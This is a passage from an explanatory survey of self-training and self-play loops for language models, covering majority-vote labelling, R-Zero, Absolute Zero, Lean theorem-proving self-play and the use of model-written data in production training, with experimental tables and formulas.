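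When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the 30 problems of one competition, it soon gave the same answer each time it attempted a given problem, and its accuracy stayed high. Once all 32 answers to a problem agree, that problem no longer affects training, just as a problem has no effect under GRPO when every answer passes. A large set, by contrast, keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers differ, and eventually the easiest way to make them agree is to give the same answer to every problem.

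*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) states that it remains unclear when training without correct labels works. The complications it lists include research showing that scores can rise even when the rewards are meaningless, or because the model had already seen the test problems. Some of the early gains in these experiments may therefore have little to do with the vote.

### What theory predicts for later rounds

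The generation–verification gap measures how much a model's judgement adds to its answers:

$$\text{gap}=\Pr[\text{the answer it selects is right}]-\Pr[\text{a single answer is right}]$$

In the example with nine votes, the gap is +13 points for the problem the model usually gets right and −13 for the one it usually gets wrong. A loop can only gain from its own judgements if the gap is positive over the whole set of problems.

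Many models don't judge their own answers well enough to improve their training data. *Mind the Gap* (2024) compared several ways for a model to check its answers to GSM8K problems, using a relative gap to measure how much the model's choices would improve the data. With one method, the gap was 7.5% for a Qwen-1.5 model with 7 billion parameters but −6.1% for the version with 14 billion, so the larger model's choices would have made the data worse. Having the model reason before giving a yes-or-no verdict produced more consistent gaps, from 1.8% to 4.0% for every Qwen-1.5 model with at least 4 billion parameters. The smallest model, with half a billion, had no positive gap with any method.

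Training a model on the answers it selects brings its individual answers closer in quality to the selected ones. As this gap closes, the loop stalls unless the model also gets better at judging answers. In majority voting, the gap is zero once all the answers to a question agree.

The other account, sharpening, comes from Huang, Block and colleagues (2024). It holds that a self-judging loop only makes a model more confident in the answers it already rates as most likely. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a simple version in which the score an answer gets is the logarithm of its own probability. If each round maximises this score, with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the previous model, the result is

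$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\lambda}$$

Unlike SPIN's rule, this one contains no dataset. With λ = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Three answers that start at 50%, 30% and 20% move to 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and to 87%, 11% and 2% after two. After three rounds, the first has 98%. The order never changes, so a right answer that starts in second place stays there and falls further behind the first with each round.

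Sharpening therefore predicts that early rounds raise pass@1, later rounds add less and less, and pass@k at large k doesn't improve. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, where self-judged training raised pass@1 but left pass@32 largely unchanged. Yuan and colleagues had similarly concluded, from the lack of progress in mathematics and logic, that their method mostly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

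Both accounts fit the early gains and the levelling off, but neither explains the collapses. Once the gap closes, the model should stop changing, and sharpening should leave it giving whatever was originally its most common answer to each problem. That answer is very unlikely to have been "1" for thousands of different competition problems. The formulas treat each problem separately, but a network with shared weights can learn a single response that wins every vote. The judge also changes as the answers change. When Shafayat and colleagues froze the votes, the collapse disappeared.

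### How far self-judged loops fall short of correct labels

Qi and colleagues measured how much worse a model performs when it is retrained without an answer key. They used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is who. Every puzzle has one provable solution, and adding people makes it harder.

The model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution several times. A solution counted as good if the share of favourable verdicts reached a threshold, and as bad if the share of unfavourable ones did. The researchers discarded the rest and trained on pairs of good and bad solutions with DPO. For comparison, they ran the same procedure but used the true solutions to decide which answers were good. All the training in the table used puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to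 eight.

| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| One self-judged round | 40.7% |
| Two self-judged rounds | 43.3% |
| Three self-judged rounds | 44.1% |
| One round with correct labels | 46.6% |
| One self-judged round, then one with correct labels | 53.2% |
| Two self-judged rounds, then one with correct labels | 52.6% |

Three rounds of training on self-judged answers left the model scoring lower than one round with correct labels did. The small gain in the third round is also doubtful. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for that round, and the table shows the best result. The other three gave scores between 40.4% and about 42.5%, all below the model's score before the round. Correct labels in the same round would have added more than nine points, so the model still had plenty to learn from these puzzles but could no longer judge its own answers well enough to improve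 reliably.

Correct labels made little difference in the first round. In a related experiment, the second round used harder puzzles, involving four or five people. A self-judged round followed by one with correct labels reached 53.3%, the same as two rounds with correct labels. When the round with correct labels came first, the self-judged round added at most 1.4 points.

Larger models came closer to the answer key. Qi and colleagues also had the model criticise a rejected solution and revise it until it passed the model's own check. They then trained the model on the last rejected version paired with the accepted one. The table compares one round of training at three model sizes, using whichever self-judged method did best.

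| Gemma 3 model | Before training | Self-judged | Correct labels | Share of the gain achieved without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| 12 billion | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The result for the largest model is the best evidence that correct labels may matter less as models improve. But it covers only one round, and the runs with correct labels appear not to have included revision, which might have raised their scores too.

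The gains were much smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 general reasoning questions, some of them proofs or open-ended science questions. Its score on a set of competition problems rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on GSM8K stayed at about 89%. They suspect the model can't reliably tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one. But a program can't check the answers to these questions, so the researchers could not determine whether the cause was bad judgement or a mismatch between the training questions and the tests.

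## Language models that write their own tasks

Loops that train on checked answers eventually gain little from a fixed set of problems. rStar-Math stopped after four rounds for roughly that reason. In some newer loops, a language model also writes the problems. A task writer makes up a problem and a solver tries it several times. Training then rewards the solver for right answers and the task writer for problems of suitable difficulty. As the solver improves, the task writer has to write harder problems to keep being rewarded, so in principle the solver never runs out of problems to learn from.

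A problem that a model has just made up has no answer key, so this kind of loop needs another way to find the right answer. It also needs some protection against problems that are hard but useless.

### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds the answers by running code. The model writes a short Python program and an input, Python runs the program, and the model tries to predict the output without running it. In other tasks, the model finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples. The same model writes and solves the tasks, under different prompts. People supply neither the problems nor the answers, but the loop isn't closed, because Python provides an outside signal for every task.

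Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the checker. They worked on mathematics and used majority-vote labels. The task writer and the solver begin as copies of the same model but train separately. Each round has three steps:

1. The task writer trains for five updates while the solver stays fixed.
2. The task writer produces 8,000 questions, and the solver votes on each one with ten answers. A question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten match the winning answer.
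3. The solver trains for 15 updates on the remaining questions, with the winning answers as labels.

The task writer's reward for a question is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\,p-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\right|$$

where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most frequent one. If five answers match, the reward is 1. If eight match, it is 0.4, and if all ten match, it is 0. The reasoning behind the formula is that the solver learns from differences between its answers to the same question. The variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one-half.

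p measures how much the solver's answers agree, although Huang and colleagues call it the solver's accuracy. If three of the ten answers are right and five make the same mistake, p is 0.5, so the question earns the full reward, passes the filter and enters training with a wrong label. An ambiguous question that the solver reads in two ways can also earn the full reward. The formula steers the task writer away from questions on which nearly all the answers agree, where the vote is most trustworthy.

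To discourage copies, the loop subtracts a penalty from each question's reward equal to the share of the batch with closely similar wording. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the final average on seven mathematics tests from 49.1% to 45.8%, and removing the filter instead lowered it to 47.4%.

The table shows that average for Qwen3-4B-Base, together with the share of labels that Google's Gemini judged correct.

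| Stage | Average mathematics score | Labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – |
| Round 1 | 48.1% | 71% |
| Round 2 | 48.4% | 56% |
| Round 3 | 49.1% | 49% |
| Round 4 | 46.5% | 42% |

The first round produced 5.5 of the 6.5 points gained over three rounds, so the loop's reputation for repeated improvement depends on a gain of about one point in the last two. Two models derived from Meta's Llama had smaller gains of 2.7 and 2.1 points.

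Still, R-Zero nearly matched training on human-labelled problems. In a separate comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% after R-Zero and 50.6% after training on human-labelled competition problems. Running R-Zero before training on the labelled problems raised the average by 2.35 points over using those problems alone. As with other training on majority-vote labels, some of R-Zero's gain may have little to do with those labels.

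### Why R-Zero declined

The smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked after three.

Wrong labels are the most obvious possible cause. The task writer learned to write harder questions. The solver from the end of the first round answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. The majority answer, which serves as the label, is wrong more often on harder questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked more labels correct than Gemini did, at 79%, 69% and 63% over the three rounds, so the labels' exact accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply by both measures.

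Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline, and suspect model collapse from training only on synthetic data. The 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline when 71% of its labels were right, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%. But this comparison doesn't rule out label errors, because fewer of them may be enough to make a small model decline.

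Performance was worse when one model played both roles. Its score peaked at 47.3% after the first round and fell to 43.9% by the fourth, when only about a third of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it has written. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but it gets its answers from Python, so mistakes shared by both roles can't lead to wrong labels.

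### Six loops over fifteen rounds

Wang and colleagues ran six loops on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds, well beyond the point where most experiments stop. The loops were Absolute Zero, R-Zero, STaR, SPIN, R-Diverse and Vanilla. R-Diverse is a method related to R-Zero and designed to keep the questions varied. The researchers built Vanilla themselves. It checks answers against known correct ones, but doesn't select questions or adjust rewards.

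| Loop | Best accuracy | Round of best accuracy | Accuracy in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 43.0% | 4 | 28.9% |
| STaR | 45.4% | 9 | 36.4% |
| SPIN | 47.6% | 7 | 37.4% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.3% | 9 | 41.6% |
| R-Zero | 48.7% | 9 | 44.3% |
| R-Diverse | 49.9% | 8 | 45.5% |

Scores in all six loops rose and then fell. The Vanilla loop, which had the correct answers, dropped the most, by 14 points. R-Zero, which had only its own votes, lost 4.4 points. The loops differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but correct labels clearly weren't enough to keep a loop from declining.

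The preprint's opening analysis labels the Vanilla run R-Zero, which makes R-Zero look much less stable than it was. The tables and appendix label that run Vanilla, and R-Zero's own run peaked five rounds later.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, R-Zero peaked in round 9, much later than the round 3 peak that Huang and colleagues found with the same base model. A round in Huang and colleagues' original experiment was 15 solver updates, whereas Wang and colleagues trained for one full pass over each round's data. The number of rounds before a decline therefore depends on the training settings as well as the method.

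Wang and colleagues sampled eight solutions from the Vanilla loop's model for each of 500 held-out problems. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems with at least one correct solution (pass@8) fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The second drop is partly because a less accurate model produces fewer correct solutions to compare. But judging by the accuracy figures, the number of correct solutions fell by only about a third, while the number of distinct ones fell by 47%, so the model's methods had also narrowed.

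Sharpening could explain the loss of variety but not the loss of accuracy.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to detect the end of useful training, based on how much new material each round contains. They fine-tune a small separate language model, M, on all the questions and answers from the previous round. The average surprise of a text x, per token, is then

$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{M(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

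where n is the number of tokens. The measure for round t compares the average surprise of the new round's data with that of the old:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

For example, if the small model's average surprise is 1.2 on the previous round's text and 1.5 on the new round's, C_t is 0.3. If both rounds have the same mix of text, C_t is zero. If the small model fit the previous round perfectly, C_t would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds, a measure of how much their distributions differ, plus the change in entropy. Entropy falls as a loop's text becomes less varied, which can bring C_t to zero even while the text is still changing.

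C_t measures only novelty, so it can detect repetition but not bad labels. A round of unfamiliar nonsense would score well.

In the Vanilla run, C_t reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across the six loops, C_t fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping a run after two consecutive rounds below that threshold gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Testing each round on held-out problems gave a slightly higher average, 47.0%, but requires problems with known answers.

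The preprint offers a more general argument about why closed loops run down. Let X be the ability that the model is supposed to acquire. If neither the data generation nor the training uses any outside information about X, then the mutual information I between the model and X can't increase:

$$I(\mathrm{model}_{t+1};X) \le I(\mathrm{model}_t;X)$$

The inequality is sound, but mutual information doesn't account for computation. The axioms of arithmetic already determine which theorems follow from them, so in this sense a new proof adds no information, even though finding it may take years. The argument shows that a closed loop can't learn facts that its starting point doesn't contain, but the loop may still get better at using what it has.

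These results come from one preprint about small models, though Wang and colleagues found the same rise and fall with Llama-3.1-8B, which peaked in round 5, and on a set of programming problems, where the peak came in round 6. The shapes of the curves are more useful than the accuracy levels. The preprint's main comparison gives the untrained 4-billion-parameter model 68% on MATH, which doesn't match the 15-round figures, although they are supposed to measure the same benchmark.

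Other loops of this kind reportedly kept improving for somewhat longer. MM-Zero and RemoteZero were still gaining in round five or six, and J-Zero had not peaked after ten rounds.

Rewarding new tasks may postpone the decline. R-Zero penalizes similar questions only within a batch, so its task writer can return to problems from earlier rounds. *OCNR* (2026) adds a detector trained on the solver's internal representations of problems it has already practised, and the task writer loses reward for problems too similar to these. The detector can catch an old problem in new words, which a comparison of wording would miss. The paper reports that the detector prevents the decline on mathematics and programming tests and lets models improve for many more rounds.

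### Filtering the tasks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether stability depends more on the rewards or on which tasks enter training. They ran a loop like Absolute Zero's for up to 700 updates, with Qwen3-4B-Base writing Python programs and predicting their outputs.

The researchers varied both rewards. They rewarded each of the solver's 16 answers either for matching Python's output or in proportion to how many of the 16 agreed with it. The task writer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, which they measured against either Python's output or the output the task writer had claimed for its program.

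They also did runs with and without a filter. The filter let a task into the training pool only if its program ran without error and gave the same output twice. Without it, any task in a readable format could enter.

As a control, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Every expression that runs in this language has exactly one value, so no task can be ambiguous. Before training, the model got about 14% of the Python test tasks right and 53% of those in the invented language. The table gives the scores after training.

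| Task writer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Filter | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true output | true output | on | 71% | 61% |
| true output | agreement | on | 67% | 63% |
| claimed output | agreement | on | 67% | 60% |
| true output | true output | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| claimed output | true output | off | 0.6% | 58% |
| true output | agreement | off | 0.2% | 38% |
| claimed output | agreement | off | 0.7% | 18% |

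Every version learned the Python task with the filter on and collapsed on it with the filter off, whatever the reward. With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers.

When the solver was rewarded for agreement, it collapsed in a familiar way. Within about 200 updates, it was giving the same answer nearly every time and was nearly always wrong. This also happened in the invented language, so Python's quirks can't be the whole explanation.

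When the rewards were correct, the solver gained nothing by agreeing with itself, and Pu and colleagues trace that failure to programs whose output can change from run to run. For example, a Python program that joins the words in a set into a sentence can print them in a different order each time it runs. Three words have six possible orders, so if all are equally likely, even the best possible solver will match a given run only one time in six. The reward is then accurate about that run but mostly random as a guide to what the solver should learn.

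The task writer's reward makes this worse. Since it equals one minus the solver's success rate, the three-word program would earn about 0.83, more than most honest puzzles would. Without a filter, the loop pays the task writer for ambiguity. In the invented language, where ambiguity is impossible, both versions with correct solver rewards stayed near their starting score. (That test had only 150 expressions, so differences of a few points there mean little.)

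Basing the task writer's reward on the true output could even speed up the collapse. On Python tasks, with no filter and a solver rewarded for agreement among its own answers, the model collapsed sooner with this reward than without it. Pu and colleagues argue that the reward leads the task writer to produce cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers agree more easily. But in the invented language, the version with this reward ended with the higher score, 38% against 18%, so the effect may not be general.

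The researchers next let a fraction of the failed tasks through, using the version with no access to true outputs in either reward. With 5% let through, accuracy on the Python test hardly changed, at 67%, but the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65% with 20% let through, but only 0.4% with 40%. Even at 40%, an average over several kinds of test remained above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

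How much leakage is safe is unclear. A run with a strict filter for its first 150 updates and a 5% leak afterwards scored 48% at update 500, while the strictly filtered run scored 69%. Yet the run with a 5% leak from the start did fine. Either the timing of the leak matters or individual runs vary a good deal.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep self-play stable. Their filter relies on a signal from outside the model, because Python runs every program twice. R-Zero also has a filter, based on its own votes, but its scores still fell. There is no equally easy way to test whether a math question written in ordinary language makes sense.

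Stable runs could also stop improving. With correct rewards and a strict filter, the model learned quickly for 160 updates while new problems kept arriving, then more slowly until about update 440 by reusing old ones, after which it stopped improving. By the end of a strictly filtered run with agreement rewards, fewer than 1% of the task writer's proposals qualified for training. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks. R-Few, the loop with short rounds from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, similarly uses a small set of human-labelled examples to guide the task writer.

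### Two hundred rounds on Lean problems

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a loop with a task writer for far longer than the others did. They used Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step of a proof. They tried to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, ranging from school exercises to undergraduate mathematics. The starting model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning in Lean.

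In each round, the solver tries every target theorem eight times. For each theorem it has never proved, the task writer produces a simpler, related one, and the solver tries that eight times too. Lean checks all the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it proves at most half the time, so easy ones don't dominate.

The task writer's reward is the product of two scores. The difficulty score is one minus the share of attempts that succeed. It drops to zero if all the attempts fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. The other score comes from the guide, a copy of the original model that reads the target and the new theorem and rates the new one:

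$$R_{\mathrm{guide}} = \max\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{relevance} + (2-\mathrm{complexity}) + (1-\mathrm{redundancy})\bigr)$$

Relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy. The reward is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, before the loop rescales it within the batch.

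In under 80 rounds, the loop proved more of the target theorems than the researchers' best method without a task writer ever would, according to a curve fitted to that method's results. By round 200, it had proved more of them than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover did with four tries per theorem.

This comparison favors the small model, because its total counts every theorem it proved at any point in about 1,600 tries per target, and it trained on those same targets. The result shows that a small model with a long training run can prove many theorems that a much larger model misses in four attempts, but not that the small model became better than the larger one at proving new theorems. The solver's pass@8 on the targets rose steadily during training, so the gains didn't come only from lucky successes adding up over many tries.

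The method without a task writer left 1,346 of the targets unproved after 4 million attempts. The loop with a task writer proved nearly 10% of these, but it took about 8 million attempts.

The guide raised the score modestly. Based on fitted curves, the share of targets proved would eventually reach 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The guide had a much larger effect on the tasks. Without it, more than 80% of the new theorems eventually had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. A statement of the form "A or B or C" is true if any one part is, so the task writer can make a theorem long and confusing while keeping it provable. Such theorems get a good difficulty score, but the solver learns little from them.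 The loop without a guide produced many more solvable theorems than the full version but proved fewer targets.

Connecting the tasks to the targets mattered more. When the task writer had no guide and saw no targets, the loop did no better than training without a task writer. Showing the task writer the targets, still without a guide, recovered most of the benefit.

Bailey and colleagues also tried a task writer that was never trained, the approach used in AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. Its tasks helped the solver at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the task writer produced.

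Diversity loss in the solver can also stop the task writer from learning. With a popular reinforcement-learning objective called CISPO, the solver's outputs became almost identical, so it proved most theorems either on every attempt or on none. The task writer received no reward in either case, and the loop performed no better than CISPO without a task writer.

This long run relied on a good deal of outside help. People chose the targets, and Lean checked every proof. During a long test run, the researchers read the generated theorems and found flaws, then wrote instructions telling the guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. OpenAI's models removed targets that looked false and supplied 2,048 examples to teach the guide its output format. The guide's judgement then stayed fixed, and Bailey and colleagues expect that a fixed guide won't be enough for the hardest problems.

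The Lean loop's 200 rounds and R-Zero's four also differ in size. The Lean loop had produced 6.3 million outputs when it passed the larger model, or about 31,500 per round. R-Zero generates 80,000 answers per round just to label and filter its questions. Measured by outputs, the Lean run was at most about twenty times as long as R-Zero's, not fifty times as the round counts imply. The Lean loop was still proving new targets when it ended.

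### When the set of provable theorems can keep growing

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask under what conditions a loop like this could continue indefinitely. They model all theorems as points in a network, where a line joins two theorems if every prover of the kind being trained has nearly the same chance of proving either one. The task writer starts from theorems the prover has learned and moves at random along the lines to neighbouring ones. The prover trains on those, and the process repeats.

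Chen and Li prove that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the network is well enough connected. For any finite set of theorems A, the lines leading out of A must make up at least a fixed fraction of all the line-ends at theorems in A:

$$|\partial A| \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\deg(A)$$

Here |∂A| is the number of lines leading out, deg(A) is the number of line-ends in A, and κ is a constant. A network that keeps branching, like a family tree in which everyone has several children, satisfies this condition. A square grid doesn't, because a block of 100 by 100 points has 40,000 line-ends and only 400 lines leading out, and the fraction keeps shrinking as the block grows.

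The proof also assumes that training errors stay small and that the prover, after practising on a sample of theorems, can prove others from the same distribution. Nobody knows whether real mathematics and real language models meet these conditions. The Lean experiment doesn't settle the question, because its fitted ceiling of 67% applies to a fixed list of targets, while the theory covers all theorems.

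That count can also grow without the prover learning much. A prover could add endless variations on the same arithmetic exercise, much as the unguided task writer in the Lean experiment kept producing provable theorems that didn't help with the targets. Chen and Li therefore propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of one the prover can already prove. If two provers can prove equally many theorems, the one whose theorems span several areas can reach more new ones. Chen and Li's improved task writer chooses neighbouring theorems that spread the training data more widely across the network.

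## Model-written data in production training, and the traits it carries over

Since 2022, developers of commercial language models have trained them on text that earlier models wrote. As in the experimental loops, models write tasks, answer them and grade the answers. But companies also bring in new human data, new checkers and new model designs, so a series of commercial models isn't a closed loop.

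### Instructions and feedback from models

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by people. Each prompt gave GPT-3 eight instructions, six from people and two of its own, and GPT-3 wrote new ones. A filter dropped any whose wording was too close to an existing instruction. GPT-3 also wrote the answers, completing a dataset of 52,000 instructions. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-3 did about as well on a standard set of tasks as an early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human-written answers.

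No checker tested the answers. When the researchers examined 200 examples by hand, 92% of the instructions made sense but only 58% of the answers were right. GPT-3 probably learned more about how to respond to an instruction than about the content of the answers. The process stopped after one generation, since the improved model didn't write a new dataset.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a model to supply feedback as well as text. First, an already helpful model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each reply against a written principle and rewrote it, and a pretrained model learned from the rewritten replies. In a second phase, a model compared pairs of replies and picked the less harmful one. A preference model learned from these choices to score replies, and its scores became the reward for reinforcement learning.

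People wrote the principles and about 42,000 of the 183,000 provocative prompts. The preference model was trained on human choices for helpfulness and on model-generated choices only for harmlessness.

### Llama 3's six rounds

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta put Llama 3 through six rounds of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained mostly on web text into an assistant. In each round, people compared answers from recent models and sometimes edited the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices. The best model so far then wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. Fine-tuning used these answers along with human-written and other synthetic data, and was followed by DPO on recent human comparisons.

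People judged recent models' answers, which gave the reward model a chance to stay accurate as those answers changed. The report describes fine-tuning as starting from the pretrained model, so the rounds were linked mainly through their data.

Meta found that its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved when they trained on programs written by its largest model, which has 405 billion. Training the largest model on its own programs didn't help and could make it worse. Meta therefore ran the programs and had the model fix those that failed, which added feedback from outside the model.

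### How DeepSeek built R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a longer chain in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It restarted training from the same pretrained model, V3-Base, each time it moved to a new dataset.

1. **R1-Zero.** DeepSeek trained V3-Base with GRPO, using rules to check final answers to mathematics problems and tests to check programs. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.
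2. **Starter data.** DeepSeek collected thousands of long, readable solutions, some of them from R1-Zero, and people cleaned them up. A fresh copy of V3-Base learned from these solutions and then went through reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. **Filtered samples.** The resulting model wrote several solutions per problem, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct and readable ones. V3 judged some answers that rules couldn't check. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other tasks, and came partly from V3's own training data.
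4. **The final model.** V3-Base trained again on all 800,000 examples. A last stage of reinforcement learning combined rule-based checks with reward models of human preferences.

DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 examples. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after this training. A base model of the same size scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning alone. At least within that amount of training, the smaller model gained more from the large model's solutions than from reinforcement learning.

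The chain produced three models from V3-Base, if R1-Zero counts as the first. Each step used something the previous model hadn't produced, such as answer keys, program tests, human editing or human preferences.

### What developers disclose

Model-written text has also moved into pretraining, the first and largest stage. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen2.5 models wrote trillions of the 36 trillion tokens on which Qwen3 trained, including textbooks, questions and code. Earlier models also extracted and cleaned text from scanned documents, which makes that text partly a model's work even though its content comes from people.

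Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes rewriting existing text for training instead of inventing new material. In one test, a model trained ten times on the original passages answered about 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 29% for a model trained once on each of ten different rewordings. Moonshot checked the rewordings against the originals and, for the full training run, reworded each collection at most twice.

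Other disclosures are vaguer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) lists web pages, data from contractors and consenting users, and data generated internally, but doesn't give the proportion of each. Some model-written text also enters training data unintentionally. In the supplement to the *Nature* version of its R1 paper (2025), DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately added synthetic data in the final stage of V3-Base's pretraining, but that some web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

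These documents show that one generation's output often helps train the next, but not how much it contributes, because the designs, the amount of computation and the human data change at the same time.

### Mixing model-written and outside data

Controlled experiments can hold those other factors constant. Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They replaced up to half of the training examples with unfiltered ones written by the model itself. The table gives the 6.9-billion-parameter model's scores after one round.

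| Task | No synthetic data | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 24.1 | 23.7 | 22.8 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Programming | 18.9 | 18.3 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 10.4 |
| Factual questions | 36.7 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Everyday knowledge | 58.3 | 57.9 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 49.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 68.2 | 67.8 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 60.3 |

Wrong answers could explain much of the decline in mathematics. If the model solved its own problems as often as it solved the test problems, about 76% of its solutions were wrong. When model-written examples made up 30% of the training set, nearly a quarter of all the solutions in the set would then have been wrong. Replacing examples also removed good ones, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

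Du and colleagues conclude that up to 20% synthetic data is safe and that larger models tolerate more. The second conclusion depends on whether the loss is measured as a share of the original score or in percentage points. With 30% synthetic data, the smallest model lost 38% of its mathematics score and the largest lost 16%, but the largest lost more percentage points (4.5, against 3.1 for the smallest).

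The preprint also gives conflicting results for repeated training. In one test with 30% synthetic data, the mathematics score fell from 24.1% to 23.8%, 21.3% and 18.9% over three rounds. But the main results give 19.3% after the first round, under what appear to be the same conditions. It is therefore unclear whether the first round did almost no harm or most of it. The claim that a model becomes overconfident before its accuracy falls relies on the 23.8% figure.

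The paper's reassurance about existing methods isn't reliable either. It puts the synthetic share at about 10% for Self-Instruct and 15% for STaR. Both figures seem too low, because Self-Instruct produced 52,000 instructions from 175, and STaR's models trained on reasoning they had written themselves. A limit for unfiltered data also wouldn't apply to STaR, which filters its solutions.

### Five to nine rounds of instruction tuning

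Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, tested whether better-chosen data could keep a loop improving. Their method, KITE, starts with human data. Each round, it adds new questions, then trains the base model from its original weights on everything collected so far.

The method first estimates which skills a model lacks from the questions it gets wrong, and asks the model to write questions that need those skills. To make the questions less predictable, it changes the probability q of each possible next token v according to the token's rank r, where the likeliest token has rank 1:

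$$q'(v)\;\propto\; q(v)\,r(v)^{\alpha}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% and α is 1, the new probabilities are 40%, 40% and 20%.

KITE then has the model answer each question several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving likelier answers more weight so that a few bizarre ones don't count as real disagreement. The score is zero if all the answers mean the same thing, and ln 4, or about 1.39, if four equally likely answers have nothing in common. The loop keeps questions with middling scores. R-Zero's filter is based on similar reasoning, but KITE has OpenAI's gpt-5-mini check and correct the answers instead of using the model's majority answer as the label.

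The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests after five rounds. The middle columns give results for models trained on the human data alone, or on the human data plus questions from the Self-Instruct method.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct questions | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1% | 71.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5% | 60.7% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
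| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3% | 47.5% | 46.7% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 45.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 59.2% |

At least about half of each total gain came from the human data, and KITE added less than one point. Every model did worse with the Self-Instruct questions than with human data alone, even though gpt-5-mini had checked their answers too, so checking answers evidently doesn't make up for badly chosen questions. Without its estimate of missing skills, KITE left Llama-3-8B at 43.2%, slightly below its score before training.

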